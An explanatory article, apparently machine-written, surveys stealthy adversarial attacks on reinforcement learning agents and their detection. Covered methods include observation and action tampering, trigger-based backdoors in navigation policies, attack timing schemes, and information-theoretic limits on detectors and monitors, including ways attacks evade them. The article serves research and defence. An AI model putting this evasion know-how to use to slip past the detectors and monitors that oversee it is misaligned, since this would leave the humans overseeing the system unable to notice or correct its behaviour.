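# Stealthy adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and their detection

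## How reinforcement learning agents work and where they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train agents that play video games, fly drones and steer robots. An agent trained this way can fail in situations that its training did not cover, and someone who understands how it makes decisions can sometimes cause such a failure on purpose. Researchers call this an adversarial attack and call the agent under attack the victim. Some attacks are obvious, such as one that turns a camera feed into static. Much of the research since 2017 concerns interference so slight, rare or plausible that neither a person nor a monitoring program notices it in time.

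### The decision process

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

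In the table-tennis video game Pong, for example, the state is the position and velocity of the ball and the two paddles. The actions are up, down and stay. The reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step. The first side to 21 wins, so the total reward for a game ranges from −21, if the agent loses every point, to +21, if it wins every point. The agent receives an observation rather than the state itself, usually the last four screen images in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs more than one image because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. An attacker can often change the observation without changing the state.

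The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point won 60 steps from now is worth about 0.55 points now.

Three quantities describe how well things are going:

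- The value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward if the agent follows its policy.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy after that.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s): how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

A critical step is one where the choice of action strongly affects the final reward. In Pong, for example, when the ball is a few frames from the agent's edge and the paddle is slightly too low, "up" saves the point and "down" loses it. While the ball is flying towards the opponent, all three actions have nearly the same Q-value, so a wrong move has almost no effect on the final reward.

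Values at neighbouring states are tied together by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns Q and always takes the action with the highest value. Other algorithms, such as PPO, A3C and TRPO, train the policy network directly.

Most published attacks are tested on two families of simulated tasks. In Atari games, the agent sees screen images and chooses from a handful of joystick moves. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the agent reads joint positions and speeds and applies forces to make a body such as the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d move forward.

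### Four points of entry

At each step, a trained agent receives an observation from its environment, and its policy turns that observation into an action. The action is sent to the motors or the game, and the environment, including any other players, then changes. Attackers can also tamper with the training that comes before this. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Rewards matter mainly during training, so for most purposes the other four are enough.

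An observation attack changes the agent's observations but not the true state of the world. The attacker needs access to the data between the sensor and the policy network, or control over something the sensor picks up. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attack on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The attacker has access to the robot's perception software, recordings of safe driving, and a matching task to practise on. The attacker uses the recordings and the practice task to build a model that predicts the next observation, a policy that stands in for the real controller, and a score for how much a situation differs from safe driving. At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would lead the stand-in policy into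 a situation unlike safe driving, then sends the changed observation to the real controller. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random noise of the same size never drove it off, but was tested only five times.

An attacker can also overwrite the agent's actions instead of its observations, which requires write access to the memory or wiring between the policy and the motors. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies drones whose flight commands sit briefly in writable memory before the motors read them. Checking the policy's inputs does not reveal this attack, because the policy works correctly and its commands are changed afterwards. With one of the four commands corrupted, an unprotected controller completed 40% of its missions and crashed in 47%. The paper's defence is a small network placed just before the motors that estimates the correct command from the drone's recent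 physical states. It raised completion to 95% with no crashes, and to 67% when the attacker corrupted all four commands at once. The network can only repair commands that the attacker overwrites before they reach it.

An attacker who can act in the same environment as the victim does not need access to the victim's hardware. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides to change lanes while the vehicles around it change speed, so that it ends up in traffic it did not plan for, even though its observations are accurate. In Pong, the attacker would control the other paddle. An attacker can train such behaviour to make the victim fail, and the result is called an adversarial policy.

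Tampering with training requires access to the data or the training run, but little or none to the finished agent's software. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) altered the 5% of a navigation policy's training steps with the largest absolute advantage. They then tested the policy on a real TurtleBot3 robot, using a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. With the patch in front of it, the robot carried out the planted behaviour in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, it reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy, so it would probably pass an ordinary acceptance test. Their method also adds a training objective that favours the planted action, which requires more control over the training run than inserting a few altered images.

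### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A white-box attacker knows the victim's network, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how each input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only watch or query the victim. Researchers mostly use white-box attacks to estimate the worst case. The robot experiment gives one measure of how much damage an attacker can still do without that knowledge. Fan and colleagues scored each run by the share of steps that broke a speed or turning limit or were lost after the robot left the track. A simple attack that pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one scored 83.9% with access to the victim's network and 34.7% through the stand-in. Their own attack, which aims at unsafe situations, went from 81.9% to 65.2%, a drop small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. A good objective seems to make up for much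 of what the attacker doesn't know about the network.

An attacker can try to make the victim do anything other than what it would have done (an untargeted attack) or steer it to a particular action, place or outcome (a targeted attack). Both kinds can be planned one step ahead or over the whole episode, and planning over the whole episode does not always noticeably lower the victim's score. In one driving simulation, Fan and colleagues raised the average number of speeding violations per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. The victim's task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen very little sign of the attack.

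The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation at one step. Most papers apply it to each input number separately, so no pixel or sensor reading may change by more than ε. The size of a change is only a rough measure of how stealthy it is, but it is easy to compute, and its use comes from earlier work on images.

### From image classifiers to policies

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest attack of this family, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised it in 2014 for image classifiers. Take a network with parameters θ, an image x with correct label y, and the loss J, which is large when the network's answer is wrong. The altered image is

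x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. If the network were linear, the output would shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs, which is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 for a Pong agent.

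A policy has no correct label to attack. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by assuming that a trained agent plays well, so that its preferred action is the right one. They treated that action, a*, as the label, and the loss becomes

J = −log π(a*|x)

Raising J makes the preferred action less likely. DQN needed one more adjustment because it always takes the top-valued action. A tiny change in the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The Q-values were therefore converted into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher values larger probabilities, and these were used only to compute the attack.

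"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested attacks on agents trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. That change is smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004), so saving the picture in that format erases it. An attacker therefore has to insert the change after the camera has digitised the scene. A defender could remove it by rounding the input, though rounding would not stop a perturbation a few times larger. When the limit applied instead to the total change, so that single pixels could change a lot, the best attack at one moment in Pong was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

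The same paper covers black-box attackers, who train their own agent on the same game, compute perturbations against it and use them on the victim. This worked less well when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but it still seriously harmed the victim's performance in most games. Accounts differ on whose work came first. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir, also in 2017, while *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) begins its account with Huang's group.

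### The state-adversarial decision process

The 2017 attack treats each observation as a separate picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied a model of what happens over a whole episode. They add an adversary ν to the Markov decision process. In true state s the adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), which must come from a permitted set B(s), typically everything within ε of s. The agent acts on the false state and the world moves from the true one:

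V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is the ν(s) inside the policy. If the ball is high but the agent sees it as low, the agent moves the paddle down and misses the ball.

If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem with the victim as part of the environment, so an attacker can solve it with reinforcement learning. The follow-up *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds a defence on this by training the agent and adversary in alternation. The defender's problem is harder, because Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state, and that a randomised policy can outperform every deterministic one.

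They also proved that the loss under the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. For γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the constant is about 19,800, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about any real agent, but it does give a reason to train a policy whose actions hardly change when its observations are perturbed.

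Training with the new penalty made agents much more robust. A white-box attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered a standard Pong DQN's score from +21 to −21, but an agent trained with the penalty stayed at +21. On Hopper, random noise lowered the average reward only from 3,168 to 2,915, while the strongest attack lowered it to 734. The best hardened agent still earned 1,403 under attack. A more obvious remedy is to train on attacked observations. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reported early results suggesting that this works against the fast gradient sign method, but a Pong agent trained this way still lost every point against the stronger attack of 2020.

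### Why an agent is not a classifier

An agent's mistake changes the state it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. An agent's errors can therefore compound, and a single wrong turn may put a robot somewhere it has never been in training. The agent can also recover from an error. If it moves a paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end, it has plenty of time to move the paddle back.

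Disturbing every step is not always the most harmful attack. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid world that has a reward of +1 in one cell and −1 in another. The routes to both cells turn right at the same junction. An untargeted attack that always pushes the agent off its preferred action also disturbs that turn, so it sometimes keeps the agent away from the −1. The paper's alternative is to train a separate policy that seeks the lowest reward, then perturb the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. Choosing the right moments can also let an attack disturb very few steps. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) cites one that needs only two steps in Pong.

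Because an agent acts over a sequence of steps, attacks on it are harder to detect in one way and easier in another. Ilahi and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell an action the agent chose from one the attacker lured it into, since a good agent also does odd-looking things. But the defender can check each observation against earlier ones, which is not possible with a classifier of unrelated photographs. In a video game, a ball cannot jump across the screen between frames, and a fake ball that appears from nowhere breaks the rules of the game however few pixels it takes up. The four-image input allows another check. Each frame appears in four successive observations, so an attacker who perturbs the whole stack afresh at every step gives the agent up to four different versions of the same frame, and a program that compares them would find the discrepancy.

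## What makes an attack covert and how covertness is measured

A covert attack escapes notice, but whose notice varies. It could be an operator watching a screen, a filter that checks single images or a statistical test on an hour of sensor data, and an attack can get past one of these and not the others. Papers that call an attack stealthy usually mean one or more of the following:

- The changes are small. The usual measure is the perturbation budget. For images, some papers also report SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical pictures.
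- The changes are rare, so the attack rate is low.
- The false observations are plausible, either one at a time or as a sequence.
- The victim's behaviour looks ordinary.
- A particular detector raises few alarms.
- People do not notice anything.

### Small changes can be easy to detect

Many papers assume that a small change will also be hard to detect. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, limit their attacker to small perturbations for this reason. They also built a detector that ignores the images. It learns from clean games how likely each action is to follow another, and raises an alarm when the current game departs too far from that pattern. In Pong, it caught all five attacks they tried from the unusual order of the paddle's moves and raised no false alarms, even though no pixel changed by more than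 0.01 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The detector did worse in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where the attacks sometimes changed only 20–30% of the victim's actions. An attacker who knew about the detector could also attack less often, but would do somewhat less damage.

A faint change can also disturb the transition between frames. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran two detectors on attacked Freeway games. Both measure how much brightness has to move to turn one frame into the next. One attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 and set off both detectors. Rotating every frame by one degree set off neither, although the rotated frames had an SSIM of only 0.82, against 0.997 for the faint attack. This is probably because a constant rotation preserves the motion between frames, whereas noise recomputed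 at each step flickers. Two other attacks with the same 1/255 limit escaped both detectors. The paper reports only whether each detector caught each attack and gives no false positive rate.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) reports how often a detector flagged two attackers in four simulated control tasks. The detector was trained on clean episodes and set to flag about 3% of them by mistake. One attacker was an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, with a small budget of 0.05 on observations scaled so that the largest normal value is 1. The other had a budget of 1. It invented a different but legitimate starting position, then showed the victim what the simulator would have produced from there. The table gives the share of episodes flagged.

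| Task | No attack | Trained adversary, budget 0.05 | Invented episode, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 76.3% | 3.0% |
| CartPole | 3.2% | 80.5% | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 87.4% | 3.1% |

The attack with twenty times the budget was the one that the detector could not find.

### Rare or plausible changes can still give an attacker away

A low attack rate does not guarantee that an attack is covert either. In a driving simulator, Sun and colleagues deleted pedestrians from the camera image as a car approached a crosswalk. An attacker might need to do this only briefly, but a person watching the feed or an object-tracking program could notice a pedestrian vanish. The other version of their attack shows the car a consistent imaginary sequence in which it has already passed the crosswalk. Nothing vanishes in this version, but anyone who looked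 at the real scene would see that the sequence was false.

Sun and colleagues define plausibility in several ways. An observation is realistic if it lies close to some state that the environment can reach. It is history-aligned if it could follow from the victim's last few observations. A sequence of observations is trajectory-faithful if it stays close to the true states. A defender can check realism and alignment with only the victim's own camera feed, but needs a second, trustworthy sensor to check faithfulness. According to the paper, no existing attack is fully aligned and faithful while also changing something that matters to the victim's decision.

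Even alignment is a weak standard, because it requires only that an observation be possible. A fair coin can land heads fifty times in a row, but most people would want to examine a coin that did, because the result is so unlikely.

When covertness is measured by how often a detector raises an alarm, the result depends on the detector used. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its attack's stealth by giving 1,000 altered states to each of two detectors. Both judge every state separately, so an attack could pass the test and still flicker from frame to frame. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports both the size of the perturbation and the score of a detector that looks for abnormal actions. One of the attacks it compares against overwrites actions directly, so it has no perturbation size.

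### Detection as a hypothesis test

A detector uses its data to decide whether an attack is happening, and it can be wrong in two ways. The false alarm rate α is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack, and the miss rate β is the chance that it raises no alarm when there is one. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that always raises an alarm catches every attack.

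Human observers also raise false alarms and miss attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten university students short videos of the CartPole and Pendulum tasks and asked whether each showed the same system as an introductory clip. The students marked 81% of the videos with the trained adversary as suspicious, but also 34% of the clean ones, so α was 0.34 and β was 0.19. They marked 32% of the videos with an attack designed to preserve the normal statistics, about the same as for the clean videos. The study had only ten participants and its CartPole clips were only ten frames long, so it is weak evidence about what a trained operator would miss.

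The best way to trade one error against the other is the likelihood-ratio test. Let P₀(q) be the probability of the recorded data q without an attack and P₁(q) its probability with one. The detector raises an alarm when

log [P₁(q) / P₀(q)] > T

The threshold T sets how much evidence the defender requires before acting. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test has fewer misses at the same false alarm rate.

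Suppose a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack shifts the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for an error x is then x − 0.5. With a threshold of T = 0, the detector raises an alarm whenever x exceeds 0.5, and the false-alarm and missed-detection rates are both 31%.

For a sequence of readings, the detector adds up their log ratios, each computed given the earlier readings. Ten independent readings from the same sensor bring both error rates down to about 6%. An attack that is hard to detect at any single step may therefore be easy to detect over an episode.

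### CUSUM

An attack can begin at any time, which causes a problem for a plain running sum. A long clean stretch drives the sum far below zero, and the attack then has to work off that deficit before the detector reacts. CUSUM, a test from 1954, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

S ← max(0, S + score − drift)

The score measures how unusual the latest reading is, and the drift allows for normal variation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. For the sensor above, the score would be x and the drift would be 0.5, making S the likelihood-ratio sum with a reset at zero.

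Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, use CUSUM in a simulated team of survey robots, one of which sends false measurements. The other robots re-measure some of the same places, and the score is the absolute difference between the two readings. In units of the measurement noise, the drift is 1.69 and the alarm threshold about 1.6. A second test flags any single difference above 2.77. Here is a made-up run with those settings:

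| Re-measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Difference − drift | −0.79 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| S | 0 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 2.45 |

None of the differences reaches 2.77, so the single-reading test stays silent throughout. CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth.

The drift also creates a blind spot, because scores at or below it never accumulate. Anand and Pappas point out that a dishonest robot that sees an honest reading before sending its own can keep every difference just within the drift and never trigger either test. A defender could remove that advantage by collecting both readings before sharing either.

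A false positive rate needs a unit, such as per step or per episode. The 3% rate in the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues is per episode. A test with a 3% false positive rate at every step would raise at least one false alarm in almost every clean episode of 300 steps, if the steps were independent. The share of a detector's alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are.

### A limit on every detector

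People who hide messages inside innocent-looking ones have the same problem as a covert attacker. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, considers two prisoners who plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. The paper limits how well the warden can spot a hidden message by any method whatever. Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the same limit to agents under attack. The detector takes the warden's place, and the letter becomes everything the victim observes and does in an episode. The limit is

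d(α,β) ≤ KL(P₀‖P₁)

where

d(α,β) = α log[α/(1−β)] + (1−α) log[(1−α)/β]

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(q) log[P₀(q)/P₁(q)], summed over all possible records q

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cachin uses base 2, which gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The bound holds because a detector reduces the whole record to either alarm or no alarm. The chance of an alarm is α without an attack and 1 − β with one, and d(α,β) is the KL divergence between those two yes-or-no distributions. Discarding information cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so d(α,β) cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions of the full records.

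If the divergence is zero, the bound implies α = 1 − β, so the detector raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack. The invented episodes in the table come very close to this.

For a detector with equal error rates e, the left side simplifies to (1 − 2e) log[(1 − e)/e]. Setting e = 0.4 gives 0.2 × log 1.5 = 0.081. So if an attacker keeps the divergence at or below 0.081 nats, any such detector is wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Setting e = 0.05 gives 0.9 × log 19 = 2.65, so a defender can get both error rates down to 5% only if the divergence is at least 2.65 nats.

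Defenders often want far fewer false alarms than misses. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate misses at least 31% of attacks. A detector that never raises a false alarm misses at least a fraction exp(−KL) of attacks, which is 37% at 1 nat.

That last formula also limits how often an attacker can use observations that never occur naturally, which a defender can flag with no risk of a false alarm. An attacker who keeps the divergence to 0.1 nats can use such observations in at most about 10% of attacked episodes.

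The bound does not include the size of the change. In a simulator without randomness, the previous observation and the action exactly determine the next observation. If the attacker's false sequences never follow that rule, the divergence is infinite, even if each number is off only in the sixth decimal place.

### How small differences add up

In the sensor example, an attack that shifts the mean by δ adds δ²/2 nats per reading. A shift of about 0.045, less than a twentieth of the normal noise, adds 0.001 nats. After 1,000 independent readings the total is 1 nat, and the floor on equal errors has fallen from nearly 50% to about 18%. This floor is only a lower bound, and the best possible test on this sensor would still be wrong about 24% of the time. After 10,000 readings, the same test would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer must therefore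 shift the readings less at each step.

The sum is valid only if each 0.001 is new evidence, meaning the divergence at that step given everything that came before, averaged over normal histories. Independent readings meet this condition automatically. Other data may not, and comparing each step separately can then mislead in either direction:

- Suppose a sensor's normal error is a calibration fault that stays fixed for the whole episode, and the attacker adds a fixed shift. The second reading repeats the first, so 1,000 readings contain no more evidence than one, and the total stays at 0.001 nats.
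- Suppose an attacker plays the victim genuine frames of Pong in shuffled order. Each frame on its own is perfectly normal, so a frame-by-frame comparison finds no divergence at all. As a sequence, it is absurd.

Cachin cites Stein's lemma, a stronger result for long records. If the defender fixes the false alarm rate and the readings are independent, the best detector's miss rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of readings, at a rate equal to the divergence per reading. Versions of the lemma cover Markov chains, which are closer to an agent's situation.

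### What the bound does not cover

The bound limits the best possible detector, and real detectors may be far worse, so their results can set a minimum for the divergence but not a maximum. On Pendulum, the detector of Franzmeyer and colleagues caught 76% of the small-budget attacks with 3% false alarms, which is possible only if the divergence was at least about 1.3 nats. If it had caught none, the divergence could still have been large.

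In the same experiments, for example, an attack trained to stay close to the normal statistics led the detector to flag none of the attacked HalfCheetah episodes, compared with 3.1% of the clean ones. Over roughly a thousand episodes, that gap is far too large to be chance. The attack was well hidden from this detector, but the attacked episodes still differed from the clean ones. A test that also flagged suspiciously low scores might have detected it.

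The likelihood-ratio test needs both P₀ and P₁, but a defender seldom knows P₁ because it depends on what the attacker plans to do. Most practical detectors therefore measure only how unusual the data would be without an attack. This works against clumsy attacks but has somewhat less power than the likelihood-ratio test against careful ones.

P₀ is hard to learn as well. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of a standard general-purpose estimator shrinks as N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 38 times as much in 17, the size of their largest task. The estimator is unworkable for the 28,224 pixel values that a Pong agent receives, so a defender has to rely on a model that makes assumptions about the environment. Such a model has prediction errors, and an attacker's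 changes can go undetected if they are smaller than those errors, even when a perfect detector would catch them.

A detector can benefit from watching something simpler than the observations. In an observation attack, the victim's policy stays the same, so the terms for its actions cancel out of the likelihood ratio. A perfect detector would therefore need the actions only to predict the next observation. But the detector by Tekgul and colleagues uses only actions, and it worked in Pong partly because a few joystick moves are much easier to model than a screen.

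Attackers also have to approximate the divergence. To train their attack, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced it with the average squared distance between the observation shown and the one predicted from the previous step. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns agents that act on camera images, includes an attack labelled "Illusory" that penalises the visual distance to a predicted frame. If the normal noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, squared distance is proportional to KL divergence. Otherwise, a small distance does not guarantee a small divergence, so the bound does not protect such an attack from detection.

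## Choosing the moment to attack

An attacker who chooses to strike only at critical steps, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the victim's paddle, can leave most of an episode alone. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this choice down as an optimisation problem. For each step t of an episode with L steps, bₜ is 1 if the attacker alters the observation and 0 if not. The attacker looks for the alterations and the values of bₜ that give the victim the lowest expected reward, subject to

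b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where Γ, the number of steps the attacker may disturb, is much smaller than L.

Trying every combination of time steps is impractical. A 400-step episode has 79,800 pairs of steps and about 83 billion sets of five, and the attacker must decide at each step without knowing what comes later. Most published methods therefore use one rule to decide when to attack and a standard technique to compute the perturbation. The methods differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know.

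### Timing from the victim's own outputs

A fixed schedule requires no knowledge at all. In 2017 Kos and Song tried perturbing every Nth frame. According to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that attack still had to alter about 120 observations per episode to do any harm. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who deleted pedestrians from a car's camera feed.)

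Kos and Song also tried attacking only when the victim's value estimate V(s) was above a threshold. According to the survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), the attacker wants to disrupt the agent when it is close to a reward. But a high value doesn't make a step critical. Just after the victim hits a shot that its opponent can't reach, for example, the victim's value estimate is high but none of its actions matter.

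The strategically-timed attack by Lin and colleagues uses the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The attacker strikes when c(s) is at least some threshold β. Here are two made-up examples from Pong:

| Situation | Up | Stay | Down | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to reach the paddle | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Ball at the far end | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

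With β = 0.5, the attacker attacks in the first situation and waits in the second. The attack tries to make the agent take its least preferred action, here "down". Lin and colleagues computed the change to the image with a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change producing a chosen output. They stopped the search once the largest pixel change fell below 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

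For a DQN, the attacker again puts the Q-values through a softmax first, so the right threshold β depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 give a gap of 0.42. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, the Q-values would be 9, 3 and −5 and the gap would be above 0.99, although no step would be more critical. The attacker therefore has to tune β separately for each victim.

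Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, it altered only 25% of steps but did as much damage as attacking every step. They reported the reward losses for each game only as curves, without figures. The DQN agents were easier to harm than the A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. When Sun and colleagues ran the same attack against their own agents, it had to attack 9.0% of steps in Pong, 4.5% in Breakout and 20% in TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

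In the TORCS run, the attack tended to strike while the car was driving straight, when the agent strongly preferred one action but a mistake did little harm, rather than near a corner, where the car was most vulnerable. Action probabilities are a weak guide to timing because they measure the agent's confidence, which is only loosely related to the harm a mistake would do.

Sun and colleagues also object that the rule considers only the current step. This is not entirely true for a DQN, because its Q-values already include later rewards. If they are accurate, the difference between the best and the worst Q-value is the reward the agent can expect to lose if it is forced to take the worst action once and then plays normally. The rule still misses combinations of mistakes, such as two wrong moves in a row that lose a point when either one alone would not. It also doesn't carry over directly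 to continuous actions such as steering angles, where there is no short list of probabilities to compare.

Keeping an agent's network secret only partly protects it. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained sequence models to predict a victim's next actions without knowing its network or how it was trained. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes a black-box attack that changes only a few pixels in each of a few selected frames. Attackers can also use tools that explain an agent's behaviour to choose when to attack.

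### Planning ahead

A model of the environment lets an attacker estimate where a wrong action will lead. Lin and colleagues used one for their second method, the enchanting attack, which steers the victim to a state that the attacker has chosen. It has four steps:

1. Train a video model to predict a future frame from the current one and a sequence of actions. This requires recordings of the game but no access to the victim.
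2. Sample 2,000 action sequences and rank them by how close the predicted final frame is to the target. Keep the best 400, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the victim's observation so that it takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Plan again from the state that results, in case the victim did something else.

To avoid the bias of picking targets by hand, Lin and colleagues played random actions from a saved point in the game and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved point and ran the attack. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately. They measured success by the distance between whole images, which is a loose standard for a game like Pong,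 where the ball takes up only a few pixels. The enchanting attack also requires the attacker to intervene at every step on the way to the target, rather than only rarely.

The critical point attack of Sun and colleagues uses prediction to find a short strike instead. At each step, the attacker first predicts where the victim will be M steps later if left alone. The attacker then goes through every possible sequence of N forced actions and predicts where each would leave the victim at that same later time. A damage function T gives the danger of a state, and the attacker strikes if

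|T(state after the forced actions) − T(state without them)| > Δ

For TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road, N is 1 and M is 3. The attacker compares 200 steering angles at every step. In one example, no angle at step 36 would do enough damage, but a wrong turn at step 64 would put the car in serious danger by step 67. The method identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

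This precision requires a lot of preparation. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction models on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, they predicted the console's memory contents because the screen doesn't give the ball's position directly. The attacker also has to write a damage function for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the agent's reward instead, but the reward predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. The search also grows quickly with the number of forced steps. Two steps in TORCS would require comparing 40,000 pairs of steering angles.

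### Training an attacker to choose

Reinforcement learning can replace the damage function. In the antagonist attack, also by Sun and colleagues, a second agent, the antagonist, observes the same states as the victim and receives the negative of the victim's reward. At each step it outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to force that action. The antagonist can attack at most N times per episode.

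The table shows how many altered steps each attack needed.

| Environment | Strategically-timed | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |
| InvertedPendulum | not reported | not reported | 2 |
| Hopper | not reported | not reported | 1 |
| Walker2d | not reported | not reported | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | not reported | not reported | 5 |

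The Atari counts appear to be for a single rally or life. Six steps can make up 9.0% of an episode only if the episode lasts about 67 steps, and a full game of Pong takes well over a thousand. At two steps per point, an attacker would need about 42 steps to make the victim lose 21–0. That is still very few, but it is more than the two steps often said to be enough to defeat a Pong agent.

The counts also depend on how much error the task tolerates. One bad step can topple the one-legged Hopper, and the fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when the robot falls over, which probably explains why attacking it took the most steps. Sun and colleagues set no perturbation budget, so the table does not show how large each change had to be. Forcing a particular steering angle may take a bigger change than making the victim choose some other action.

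Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed allowance with a reward for restraint. Their attacker is a DQN with two actions, attack and wait, and its reward is

½ (success rate − attack rate) + ½ (share of the possible score that the victim has lost)

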